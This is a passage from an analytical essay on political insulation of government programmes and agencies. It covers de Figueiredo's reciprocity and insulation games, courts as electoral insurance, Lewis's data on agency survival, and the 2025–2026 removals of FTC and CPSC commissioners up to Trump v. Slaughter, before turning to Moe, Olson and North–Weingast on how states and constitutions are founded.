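De Figueiredo turned Moe's assumptions into two games. In the first, which he calls the reciprocity game, nobody can protect a programme. Say the hauliers want their licensing agency and the railways want a subsidy for rail freight. In each round an election puts one side's allies in office, the hauliers' with a fixed probability p and the railways' with probability 1 − p. The winners set up their own programme and, if their rival's programme is in place, decide whether to abolish it. In each round a side gets 1 if only its own programme exists and 0 if only its rival's does. If both exist, each side gets b, which is between 0 and 1.

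A side always gains more in the short run by abolishing its rival's programme, so it will hold back only if it fears retaliation. De Figueiredo therefore assumes that each side leaves the other's programmes alone until the other abolishes something, and from then on abolishes whatever it can. This is the harshest punishment that a side would actually carry out, so if it can't deter abolition, no milder one can.

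Let d be the weight a side gives to the next round's payoff (the δ of earlier examples). Its choices are worth:

- b/(1 − d) if it always spares its rival, because it gets b in every round.
- 1 + dp/(1 − d) if it abolishes, because it gets 1 now and then 1 in each later round that it wins.

Sparing is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives b ≥ 1 − d + dp, or b ≥ 1 − d(1 − p). Since 1 − p is the side's chance of losing, the formula means that a side will give up more for peace if it is more likely to lose. With d at 0.9, the smallest shared payoffs that sides of different strength would accept are:

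| Chance of winning each round | Smallest acceptable shared payoff |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.91 |

Evenly matched sides will spare each other's programmes if sharing is worth at least 0.55 to each. If one side wins nine times in ten, sharing has to be worth at least 0.91 to that side, because its rival will seldom be in a position to retaliate. The weaker side would settle for 0.19, but peace requires both sides to accept. At a shared payoff of 0.7, both programmes would therefore be safe only if elections were close.

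The pattern holds even if retaliation lasts only four rounds instead of forever. The thresholds then become about 0.62 for the even side and 0.92 for the dominant side.

De Figueiredo thought this result contradicted Moe, who expected today's winners to be more vulnerable as uncertainty grew. Greater uncertainty does expose winners to more sabotage, but it also exposes their opponents, so each side has a reason not to sabotage the other. De Figueiredo applied the game mainly to parliamentary systems, where a new majority can repeal any protective clause and mutual restraint may be the only thing that protects a programme.

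Sharing must also increase the total benefit. At even odds the threshold is 1 − d/2, which is above 1/2 for any d below 1. If the two programmes merely split a fixed benefit of 1, each side gets 1/2, so the sides will never spare each other, however close their elections. De Figueiredo suggests several reasons why sharing might increase the total. Programmes may work better when nobody keeps scrapping and rebuilding them, and two groups may care most about different things. The hauliers might mind the rail subsidy much less than losing their licences.

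Sides that dislike risk can also gain from compromise in a fight over a single policy. For example, hauliers and railways might fight over a tax on lorries, on a scale from 0 (the hauliers' ideal) to 1 (the railways' ideal), with each side's loss equal to the square of the rate's distance from its ideal. Both sides then prefer a steady middle rate to large swings. If each is equally likely to win and d is again 0.9, the hauliers would accept any rate up to 0.67 and the railways any rate from 0.33 up. If the hauliers win nine times in ten, they will accept nothing above 0.3, but the railways will accept anything from 0.1 up, so a deal is still possible on terms much closer to what the hauliers want. The range of possible deals disappears only when the hauliers' chance of winning rises above about 99.7 percent.

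This qualifies the first result, which depended on both sides getting the same payoff. A dominant side may refuse an equal compromise but accept an unequal one. However, a bargain at 0.2 leaves the railways with most of what they would have lost without one.

### Does doubt or turnover produce the restraint?

De Figueiredo presents his finding as one about uncertainty, but a comparison in his footnotes points to a different cause. If the two sides alternated in office on a fixed timetable, the next election would not be in doubt, and sparing the rival would be worthwhile whenever b was at least 1/(1 + d), or 0.53 when d is 0.9. The threshold rises slightly, to 0.55, when each election is a coin toss. A side that breaks the peace under the timetable is sure to suffer for it in the next round, while under the coin toss it might win several times in a row and escape for years. Sides restrain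 themselves because their rivals will have a turn in office, and uncertainty about when that will happen makes restraint a little harder.

Veto points make it harder still. De Figueiredo extends the game to a government in which a side must control several institutions at once to change a policy. Once a side has abolished its rival's programme, the obstacles that normally protect laws keep the rival from restoring it. With three institutions, each won or lost independently, the threshold at even odds rises from 0.55 to about 0.65. For a side with a 90 percent chance of winning each institution, it rises from 0.91 to more than 0.99. Because election results are linked in practice, the real effect would be smaller.

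### Who pays for protection?

When veto points make protective clauses hard to repeal, winners can protect their programmes instead of trusting their rivals. The following rule for when they would do so is a simplified illustration, not de Figueiredo's own formula. Suppose protection lowers a side's payoff by k in every round but guarantees that its programme survives. A protected programme is then worth 1 − k per round. An unprotected one is worth 1 now and, on average, p in each later round, where p is the side's chance of winning, because opponents suspend the programme whenever they win. Protection is worthwhile if k is less than d(1 − p), where d is the discount factor.

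When d is 0.9 and k is 0.3, a side that wins half the time will insulate its programme, because k is less than d(1 − p), which is 0.45. If the side wins nine times in ten, d(1 − p) falls to 0.09 and it won't insulate. In the reciprocity game, d(1 − p) was also the most that a side would give up to keep the peace. Sparing a rival and insulating a programme both mean giving something up today for security after a defeat, so a side that rarely loses won't give up much for either.

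The paper's own insulation game is more complicated because each side's choice affects the other's. A side decides whether to insulate the first time it wins office. If it does, nobody can ever remove its programme, but the programme yields only a fraction of its normal value. The side can also abolish its rival's programme without fear of retaliation, unless the rival has insulated too. With d at 0.9 and a shared payoff of 0.5, de Figueiredo's conditions give these results:

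| Value left after protection | Evenly matched sides | One side wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Both insulate | Both insulate |
| 80% | Both insulate | Only the weaker side insulates |
| 50% | Neither insulates | Only the weaker side insulates |
| 20% | Neither insulates | Neither insulates |

Protecting a programme from opponents reduces its value. When one side is likely to keep winning, there is a wide range of reductions that only its rival will accept. The weaker side will give up half the value of its programme because it would otherwise have nothing in nine rounds out of ten. The stronger side prefers a programme that works well, and accepts that it will occasionally have to rebuild it. Evenly matched sides both protect their programmes if the loss of value is small, and neither does if it is large.

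Groups that seldom win end up with agencies bound by restrictive procedures and rigid mandates, while the dominant group's agencies can adapt. The public may then conclude that the weaker group governs badly and give it even fewer chances.

In the 2002 published version of his paper, de Figueiredo concluded that the conditions for insulation are rare, so electoral competition should not count as a primary cause of bureaucratic inefficiency. That seems too strong. His game allows two evenly matched sides to both insulate their agencies when insulation has few drawbacks. He reached his conclusion partly by assuming that groups create agencies at a steady rate, so that the usual winners build most of them. But a group that has waited decades for power may build several agencies at once, as the wave of new regulators in the early 1970s suggests. The number of insulated agencies depends on who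 was in power when governments were expanding, which we can't learn from the model.

### What counts as uncertainty?

De Figueiredo defines political uncertainty as greatest when each side has an even chance of winning, so a side that wins 10 percent of the time faces exactly as much uncertainty as one that wins 90 percent of the time. Yet the weaker side insulates its policies over most of the range in the table, and the stronger side hardly ever does. Because uncertainty in this sense cannot explain the difference, he thinks scholars should look at electoral strength instead.

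He concedes in a footnote that his disagreement with Moe depends on this definition. If uncertainty means a group's own chance of losing, a meaning Moe's term also covered, then his results support Moe, because groups more likely to lose have more reason to insulate. *Strategic Delegation?*, which describes an experiment with American state legislators, notes that political scientists still disagree about how to define and measure electoral uncertainty.

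The substantive part of the objection still stands. Moe wrote as if fear of defeat affected winners in general, but de Figueiredo showed that it should affect some far more than others. A theory of why government agencies are ineffective therefore needs to account for who built them.

### Radio and tariffs

De Figueiredo looked at early radio regulation to see what secure winners do. At the start of 1919 the United States had no broadcast radio stations, and by 1922 it had 564, whose signals interfered with one another. The courts held that Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, had no power to refuse a licence. Broadcasters wanted a regulator to stop the interference and limit competition, and almost nobody opposed them. Listeners were unorganised and likely to remain so.

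Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and told it to serve the "public interest", with few other limits on its choices. When the Federal Communications Commission replaced it in 1934, Congress gave the new agency the same broad powers and left judges little room to overturn its findings. De Figueiredo argues that the industry accepted such a flexible agency because it did not expect an enemy to capture the commission.

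The case fits his theory, but other explanations fit it too. Congress may have left the details open because it could not foresee how a new technology would develop. Congress also gave the broadcasters' agency some protection by setting fixed terms for its commissioners and limiting how many could belong to one party. Lewis lists both as limits on presidents.

His other case is the American tariff. Republicans, who wanted high tariffs, controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses from 1871 to 1931. Democrats, who wanted low ones, controlled both in five, and the parties split control of the other seven. Republicans raised tariffs in 1890, Democrats cut them in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. The Republicans' act of 1909 was an exception, since it reduced tariffs. Democrats cut them again in 1913, and Republicans raised them in 1922 and 1930. In 1934 the Democrats instead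 handed much of the control over tariffs to the president. Presidents answer to the whole country and tend to favour freer trade than Congress does, so even a Republican president might keep tariffs lower than a Republican Congress would.

The party that usually lost had thus insulated its policy by giving up some of its own control in Congress, while the party that usually won had never done so. This is close to what the insulation game predicts. The swings before 1934 are weaker evidence for the reciprocity game. De Figueiredo says the swings would not have happened if the parties had been more evenly matched, but if both parties saw little value in a moderate tariff, they would have kept reversing each other anyway. He offers both cases as illustrations and does not claim that they test the theory.

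### Courts as insurance

An insulated licensing agency protects only the hauliers. Politicians who expect to lose can also create institutions that protect whoever is out of office, including their current opponents. Scholars have used this idea to explain why governments tolerate independent courts.

Ramseyer (1994) argued in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* that politicians who appoint like-minded judges make it harder for their successors to scrap their policies. But they must also govern with judges their predecessors chose, so they "will necessarily have less impact over policy while in office" (quoted in Aydın 2013, *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*). Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of constitutional courts in Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia, describes judges' power to strike down laws as "insurance" for politicians who may lose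 elections. By this account, Mexico's ruling party strengthened the courts in 1994 because it feared losing the power it had held for decades.

Suppose that when judges obey the government, a party gets 10 for each term in office and 0 for each term out of it. Independent judges stop the government from doing some of what it wants and from harassing its opponents, so with them the party gets 8 in office and 4 out of it. If its chance of winning each election is p, the party averages 8p + 4(1 − p) a term with independent judges and 10p with obedient ones, so it does better with independent judges if p is below 2/3. Two evenly matched parties would each average 6 with independent judges and 5 with obedient ones, so both would want independent judges. A party that wins nine times in ten would average 7.6 with independent judges and 9 with obedient ones, so it would prefer obedient ones.

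Whether parties defend the court also depends on how it rules. If its rulings became so intrusive that holding office was worth only 5, evenly matched parties would average 4.5 with independent judges and 5 without them, so neither would defend the court. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, made moderate judicial doctrine one of three conditions for independent judicial review to last. The other two are that elections are competitive enough and that the parties are sufficiently averse to risk and concerned about the future.

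In Stephenson's model the court helps rival parties to enforce mutual restraint, so his explanation resembles the reciprocity game more than the insulation game. It also has the same weakness, which Aydın raises by asking why politicians should believe that the next government will respect a court it could attack. A government has a reason to leave the court alone if it expects to lose some day, but not if it expects to win forever or thinks it can use the judges to make sure it does.

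### Do competitive elections produce independent courts?

The broadest support for the theory comes from *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2014), a study of when countries first gave courts the power to review laws. Ginsburg and Versteeg collected data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011, and their statistical model accounts for lasting differences between countries and for countries' influence on one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, but no general evidence for three rival explanations: the spread of ideas, federalism, and pressure to follow international norms.

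Giving a court power on paper does not guarantee that politicians will leave it alone, and Aydın's study of judicial independence in practice was less favourable. She compared 97 democracies using averages for 2000 to 2008. Experts in each country had rated how free its judges were from outside influence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the averages ran from 0.64 in Venezuela to 9.09 in Denmark. She measured political competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs. In Moldova, for example, the winners of the 2001 election took 71 of 101 seats and the runners-up 19, which counts as weak competition. The 56 to 34 result in 2005 counts as stronger.

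Aydın then examined how the effect of competition varied with how well a country protected freedoms such as speech and association. She also accounted for income, the legal system, the form of government and constitutional guarantees for judges. In a country with strong freedoms, moving from the least to the most competition raised the predicted independence of the courts from about 4 to 7. In a country that held contested elections but protected freedoms poorly, the same change lowered it from about 6 to 2.

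Her explanation is that governments facing defeat can try to avoid it as well as insure against it. An obedient court can disqualify an opposition leader, close a hostile newspaper or ruin a party's finances. This works best where parties depend on a single leader, the government controls much of the media, and voters are used to interference with judges. Aydın cites a comparison of Russia and Ukraine during the 2002 and 2003 campaigns, which found that politicians had more incentive to pressure judges in Ukraine, where elections were closer. In 2004 Ecuador's president and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges after a failed attempt to impeach him, though public protests later helped drive him from office.

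Her evidence has limits, most of which she acknowledges. The ratings are opinions, and independent courts may themselves make elections more competitive. She compared countries' averages, so she could not observe what any government did as its prospects worsened. Only 13 of the 97 countries scored below 0.5 on her 0-to-1 competition scale, so her predictions for weak competition rest on few cases. A narrow gap in seats also makes it hard for a government to pass any law, including one that punishes judges. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* argues that divided legislatures can make courts more independent for this reason, however likely the government is to lose the next election.

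Still, Aydın and the supporters of insurance theory may both be right, because they measured different things. A party that fears defeat could give judges the power to strike down laws and then put pressure on the same judges during the next campaign. In Aydın's results, constitutional guarantees for judges had no significant relation to their actual independence. De Figueiredo's games leave out the possibility that a government uses its power to raise its own chance of winning, because p never changes, whatever the winners do. A close election may tempt a government to use its power this way.

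Epperly (2022), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, found that national leaders who lost power between 1960 and 2004 were significantly more likely to go unpunished where courts were independent. Judicial independence may not explain the whole difference, since countries that respect their judges may also be less inclined to jail their former leaders.

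## Do protected institutions outlast the coalitions that made them?

Economists explain why a firm lasts by asking whether the people who formed it still gain from staying in it. Moe thinks this makes little sense for a government agency, which lasts until a legislature passes a law to close it. Hauliers who secured a licensing agency can later quarrel, go bankrupt or lose all their allies in the legislature, and the agency will carry on.

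Moe writes that an agency "can live forever as long as no new legislation is passed", and because of veto points, defending the agency takes fewer people than creating it did. If a friendly president vetoes a repeal, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to save the agency. These senators need not have supported the original law, or even like hauliers, and Moe notes that they may come together for a single vote.

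Lewis asked why a new majority would not simply repeal its predecessors' protections. He accepts that veto points make repeal hard but calls that "only half the story". He thinks that if protected agencies survive hostile elections, it must be partly because Congress does not want to get rid of them.

### How long do agencies last?

Many people believed that government agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, covered 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. But Lewis points out that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies, because it left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973.

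Lewis instead used the government's official manual to list the agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, multilateral bodies, and educational and research institutions. Of the 423 he found, 250 (59 percent) ended before 31 December 1997. The median duration was ten years and the mean was 14.5. Both figures would be higher if they included the survivors' full lifetimes, but Lewis could not follow agencies past 1997.

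These results are hard to reconcile with Moe and Caldwell's claim that anything embedded in American law was virtually guaranteed to survive. However, Congress had created only 42 percent of the agencies by statute. Presidents and department heads had set up the rest by executive action, and their successors could often abolish them without Congress. Moe's argument about veto points does not apply to such agencies, so the 59 percent figure overstates how often the argument failed.

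Still, a statute did not guarantee an agency's survival. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995.

### Which protections helped?

Lewis recorded five features that limit a president's control of an agency, including creation by statute, exemption from the White House's normal budget review, fixed terms and party limits.

The fifth feature was exclusion from the president's reorganisation authority, which Congress regularly granted from 1945 until the early 1980s. Under its most common form, a president sent Congress a plan to merge or abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress acted against it within a set time. An agency's defenders could normally save it by blocking a vote to abolish it, but under this authority they had to organise a vote against the plan before the deadline. Congress therefore exempted some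 classes of agency. The authority lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the procedure Congress used to reject plans.

Lewis then estimated how each feature affected survival, holding constant the others and such things as whether the agency regulated business, had its own line in the budget or was meant to be temporary:

| Feature | Agencies with it | Estimated chance of lasting fifty years |
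|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exempt from normal budget review | 9% | Close to 60%, against 20% without it |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | About 35%, against 25% without it |
| Limit on members from one party | 5% | More than twice as high |

Agencies outside the reorganisation authority also lasted much longer, but only one of them ended (the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare), so Lewis warns against relying on the size of that estimate. The result for fixed terms is the weakest in the table, passing only a lenient test of statistical significance. The fifty-year figures depend heavily on his model, because he could follow only agencies from 1946 and 1947 for that long.

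Contrary to this pattern, agencies with a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by a board or commission. Critics have long complained that commissions are slow and plan badly, which may make them easier targets. But Congress usually gives commissions fixed terms and party limits, which together more than make up for the disadvantage. Lewis's estimates imply that a regulatory commission created by statute would have about a 26 percent chance of lasting fifty years without either protection, and about 69 percent with both.

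An agency's risk of ending in a given year was 65 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk was about 60 percent higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. These results support Moe's claims that new governments attack their predecessors' agencies and that the attacks succeed more often when no rival party can block them.

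### Why might Congress leave protected agencies alone?

Lewis's explanation starts with the middle legislator, whose vote decides a close majority. Abolishing an agency takes time and makes enemies, so this legislator will put up with one that does roughly what he wants.

Suppose he would like the haulage agency to issue 500 licences a year, and would bother to abolish it only if the number fell below 200 or rose above 800. If the president controls the agency, one president's appointee might issue 100 licences and the next president's 1,000, and either number would put the agency in danger. If a commission with fixed terms and members from both parties runs it, the number might stay between 400 and 600, and no majority will bother to abolish it.

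This reasoning can hold even if the law also shields the commission from Congress. The commission would then stay close to the wishes of the Congress that created it. Voting scores from 1947 to 1996 show that the middle of Congress moved slowly, while presidents' positions jumped whenever the White House changed hands, so an agency that suited an earlier Congress would usually suit a later one.

Lewis considers whether agencies under presidential control would moderate their policies to avoid abolition. He answers that presidents sometimes misjudge what Congress will accept, or take a chance while Congress is not paying attention.

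He also had to separate his explanation from the simpler one that protected agencies are harder to abolish. Opponents of an agency created by statute, for example, need another statute to abolish it. But fixed terms and party limits do little to make abolition harder, and agencies with these features also lasted longer. This is a sensible test, though it relies on the weak result for fixed terms and on only 23 agencies with party limits.

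The more serious gap is that Lewis could not measure policy across hundreds of agencies. He assumed that protected agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, and showed only that they last longer. Perhaps Congress tends to protect agencies whose work already has loyal supporters, and those supporters keep the agencies alive. Lewis allowed for the type of work each agency did and the politics at the time it began, but acknowledged that he could not measure how much support each agency had from its clients.

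Lewis also counted whether organisations survived, not whether their functions did. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four narcotics agencies. Lewis counted four deaths, although people who wanted stronger enforcement got something better than the agencies they lost. In almost every case, a new or existing agency took over the dead one's work.

Opponents can also take over an agency without abolishing it, and the agency would still count as having survived. Lewis cites a study by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, which found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) through appointments, despite its members' fixed terms.

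Presidents disliked protected agencies even when they had helped to create them. As president, Truman complained that transport policy was fragmented and came to support a single department he could direct. Lewis predicted in 2004 that protected agencies would keep accumulating and that presidents would find the government increasingly hard to manage. In 2025, President Trump began dismissing the people who ran these agencies.

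### The dismissals of 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, polices unfair business practices. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party. The law lets presidents remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed Commissioner William Humphrey over policy disagreements. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the dismissal was illegal and that Congress was entitled to limit the president's removal power in this way.

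Legislators relied on that ruling, *Humphrey's Executor*. Within weeks, the House added similar protection to the bill creating the NLRB. Congress later built dozens of agencies on the same model, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. In May he dismissed three Democrats at the CPSC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), he removed dozens of protected officials from independent commissions, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

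At first the protections worked. A federal judge reinstated the three CPSC members on 13 June (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Lets Trump Oust Top Consumer-Safety Officials*, 2025), and another judge ruled for Slaughter in July.

The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and Howe (2025), in *Trump administration urges the court to pause a ruling*, quotes its complaint that reinstatement would transfer control of the CPSC from Trump to three people appointed by President Biden. Fixed terms are meant to have this effect, since a Congress that gives commissioners seven-year terms expects some of them to serve under a president who would not have chosen them.

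On 23 July 2025 the Supreme Court let the CPSC dismissals take effect while the appeal continued. In its order, *Trump v. Boyle*, the Court briefly explained that the commission used executive power in a similar way to the NLRB, and that it had already allowed Trump to remove a member of that board. In September the justices allowed him to remove Slaughter while they considered her case. Justice Elena Kagan objected that he might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

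The Supreme Court issued the final decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. By six votes to three, the justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that presidents may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, judges alleged violations and sues companies. He concluded that those who use the president's power must answer to the president.

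Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the 1935 ruling when it designed many agencies. Roberts replied that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping power it should never have had. He added that agencies free of the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. Lewis had assumed much the same thing to explain why protected agencies last, but Roberts gave it as a reason to end the protection.

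Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values. She noted that more than a dozen presidents had accepted such agencies, and she thought elected politicians were better placed than judges to balance the competing values.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, differently. It ruled the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, against Trump's attempt to dismiss a Fed governor. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the justices found that his administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Reserve's distinct history.

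### Repeal, reinterpretation or executive action?

Congress did not repeal the protections against removal at the FTC or the CPSC. Trump dismissed commissioners at both agencies while the courts still read the law as forbidding this. Because the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect early, he controlled both commissions long before the justices decided whether he was entitled to.

But executive action alone would not have ended protection at the two commissions. Roosevelt had done almost the same thing in the 1930s and lost in court. Trump won because a majority of justices now read the Constitution differently. The Court had been moving toward this reading for some time, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the 1935 ruling to new kinds of agency.

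Moe's account of veto points does not cover this route. A repeal needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, but a president and a Senate majority can appoint judges without the House. Republican presidents appointed all six justices in the majority. Winning elections can therefore help opponents undo a protection they lack the votes to repeal, though the appointments do not show that the justices decided the case for partisan reasons. This method is slow because it depends on when seats on the Court become vacant.

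Presidents weakened other protections by executive action, without waiting for a ruling on the commissions. Reagan's 1981 order on White House review of new rules left out independent commissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court case that a 2025 Trump order extended this review to many of them. He also cited a 2026 rule that removed the normal protections against dismissal from tens of thousands of government posts. The rule affects the professional staff whom Moe expected founders to rely on.

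Some protections also turned out to depend on others. The law allows no more than three FTC commissioners from one party, which in practice had left two seats for the opposition. Sotomayor observed that a president who can fire commissioners at will can get around this limit by dismissing every member of the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

Moe was right that an agency can survive without its founders. The FTC and the CPSC still exist, and the CPSC, which is in Lewis's data, would count as a survivor. Their protections lasted over a century at the FTC and 53 years at the CPSC, far longer than the coalitions that wrote them. But founders want more than an agency's survival, and they can lose what they wanted even if nobody passes a new law.

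### When veto points protect the president

Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, very possibly because it believed no president would control them. Presidents now control those powers and can use several agencies together. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, Gorsuch wrote, but not new rules and prosecutions from others as well.

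Congress could try to take the powers back, but the president can veto the bill. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect": Congress can give a power away by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover it. In the haulage example, 34 senators and a friendly president could save the licensing agency from repeal. If a later president uses the agency against the hauliers, 34 senators are also enough to stop Congress from taking it away from him or her.

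Moe had become more worried about presidents too. In 1989 he had described them mainly as leaders who wanted a bureaucracy that worked. William Howell and Moe's *Trajectory of Power* (2025) is about the rise of what they call the strongman presidency. They argue that conservatives who wanted to cut back the regulatory agencies could not do so through Congress, so they turned to a president strong enough to act alone. On this view, veto points protected the agencies but also gave their opponents a reason to look for a way round Congress.

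The ruling leaves some protections in place. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could also require a quorum or more than a bare majority for each decision. On a commission of five with a four-vote rule, the president's three members could not make a decision without the vote of a member of the other party.

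Quorum and voting rules can stop a president from using an agency, but they cannot make the agency do its work. If a president whose supporters want fewer safety standards dismisses enough commissioners to break the quorum, the agency cannot issue any. According to Product Law Perspective, the Consumer Product Safety Commission lacked a quorum from 2025 until the Senate confirmed two new members in August 2026. These rules therefore suit founders who fear what an agency might do to them more than founders who need it to act.

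The hauliers need their agency to act, since somebody has to refuse licences to their competitors. In the earlier example, protection reduced the agency's value to them from 10 to 7 a term, and over two terms it was worthwhile if their chance of losing the next election was above 60 percent. That assumed the protection would hold. Let r be the chance that it fails when a hostile president tests it, leaving them with nothing in the second term. If q is their chance of losing, a protected agency is now worth 14 − 7qr, while an unprotected one is still worth 20 − 10q. Protection is worthwhile only if q is above 6/(10 − 7r):

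| Chance that protection fails | Protection is worthwhile if the chance of losing is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 60% | Never worthwhile |

Hauliers who no longer trust fixed terms might do better to rely on the limit of 500 licences and the right to sue, because a president can't change the statute by dismissing the agency's head. But these protections work only if judges are willing to enforce them.

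## Does the argument apply to the making of constitutions?

The hauliers could impose their agency because a constitution already set out how laws were passed and who had to obey them. In his main argument, Moe takes such rules for granted, but the founders of a state may have none. If nobody yet has the right to decide for everyone, nobody can impose a constitution by law, and the founders may have to agree on one that suits them all.

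Moe answers that economists who imagine free people making deals without a government usually still assume some law, since their traders own their goods and somebody enforces their contracts. Without that law, the strong can take what they want, and the weak are "free to be robbed, free to be murdered, free to be enslaved". He says the same is true when rules exist but are vague, changing or in dispute.

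Suppose a village grows 10 units of food a year. An armed band starts to raid it, taking 6 and destroying another 2, so the villagers keep 2. The band then offers to stop raiding if the villagers give it 7 a year and obey its laws. The villagers accept because they will keep 3 instead of 2, and the band also gains, since it gets 7 instead of 6. A historian who began with the raids could describe the founding of this small state as a bargain that benefited everyone, even though the villagers have 7 less than they did before the band came.

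### Rulers who gain from restraint

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of the state on cases like this one. In *Power and Prosperity*, published posthumously in 2000, he distinguished roving bandits, who rob and move on, from stationary bandits, who stay and rule. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, while a stationary one wants his subjects to keep producing so that he can tax them again next year.

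Suppose a country would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A ruler who takes 80 percent gets 16, because output falls to 20. If he takes 50 percent, output is 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can raise. If the rulers are instead a larger group who also earn 30 percent of the country's income, high taxes shrink their own earnings, so they do best with a rate of about 29 percent. Olson called this an encompassing interest, a stake in society large enough that the rulers share much of the harm they cause.

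The subjects benefit from this restraint, but they have no say in it. They would be even better off with a tax of 20 percent, but the lone ruler won't offer that because his revenue would fall from 25 to 16. A ruler who expects to lose power next month has even less reason to hold back.

Douglass North was similarly pessimistic about rulers. According to Moe, North thought they often reject institutions that would make the country richer, partly because such institutions can threaten their hold on power. The landlord who refused land reform had the same reason. But Moe criticizes North for treating this as a side issue and focusing on explaining cooperation. Moe prefers Olson's emphasis on coercion, but faults him for ignoring other scholars' work on how rulers can make believable promises.

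### What happened to the English king?

The best-known work on such promises is a 1989 article by North and Weingast on seventeenth-century England. English kings needed to borrow from rich men to pay for their wars. But a king who could overrule the courts could also refuse to repay, as Charles II did when he stopped payments to his bankers in 1672.

Suppose a king could borrow 100 for a campaign that would bring him 130. If he repaid 110, he would be 20 ahead. Once he had the money, though, he could keep all 130 by not repaying. Lenders would foresee this and refuse to lend, so his power to default would leave him with nothing. North and Weingast argued that the settlement after 1688 solved the problem by giving Parliament and independent judges enough power to hold the king to his word. Lenders could then expect repayment, and the king could borrow.

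Moe accepts that this arrangement turned out well for later monarchs. But he objects to the usual scholarly view that king and lenders created parliamentary government because both stood to gain. The kings at the time did not see it that way. They resisted fiercely, and it took violence and revolution to settle the matter. In the example, being able to borrow is worth 20 to the king. If he has to give up control over taxes and judges in return, which he values at 50, he is 30 worse off and has good reason to fight.

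Saying that "the monarchy" benefited is also misleading, because it treats two kings as one person who weighed the costs and made a deal. James II fled in 1688 after William of Orange landed with an army. Parliament then offered the throne to William and his wife Mary, along with a declaration of limits on royal power. James lost his crown, while William, who had not been king of England before, may well have gained from the bargain.

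Most people in England were not party to the settlement either. They could not vote, and their taxes helped to repay the loans. Scholars in this tradition add that secure property rights made the whole economy grow, so ordinary people may have gained in the end. Moe argues that that claim needs separate evidence, because a deal between a king and his creditors doesn't show how everyone else fared. The promise to repay helps explain why later monarchs kept the settlement, but it does much less to explain how the settlement began.

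### Pacts between rivals

The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied more recent transitions to democracy, in Latin America and Eastern Europe. He asked why a party that loses an election would accept the result when it could try to seize power. He answered that it will accept defeat if it expects a fair chance of winning later and thinks it can protect its interests in the meantime.

Suppose two armed parties agree to hold elections. The winner gets 10 for the term and the loser gets 4. Either party could go back to fighting, which would bring it an average of 5 a term after subtracting the damage. Over two terms, a party that has just lost would get 10 by fighting. If it waits, it gets 4 now and an average of 4 + 6p next term, where p is its chance of winning the next election. Waiting is at least as good as fighting if p is 1/3 or more. When this is true of both parties, the constitution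 needs no outside enforcer.

Moe does not dispute this reasoning, but he asks how the agreement affects everyone else in the country. There might be a third group, unarmed farm workers, who got 3 under the old regime. If the two parties agree on a constitution that protects large estates and forbids strikes, the workers get 2. They can't threaten the peace, so neither party needs to offer them anything. In Moe's description, two groups strong enough to endanger each other have made an agreement and imposed it on everyone else.

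Colombia had a pact of this kind from 1958 to 1974. Its Liberals and Conservatives, whose supporters had been killing one another for years, took turns in the presidency and shared government posts equally. This shut other parties out of office. But it also helped to end the fighting, and voters had approved the plan in a plebiscite, so many Colombians who belonged to neither party probably gained. Moe claims only that nothing in such a pact guarantees that outsiders will be better off, which is easier to defend than the claim that they will lose.

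### Coordination without consent

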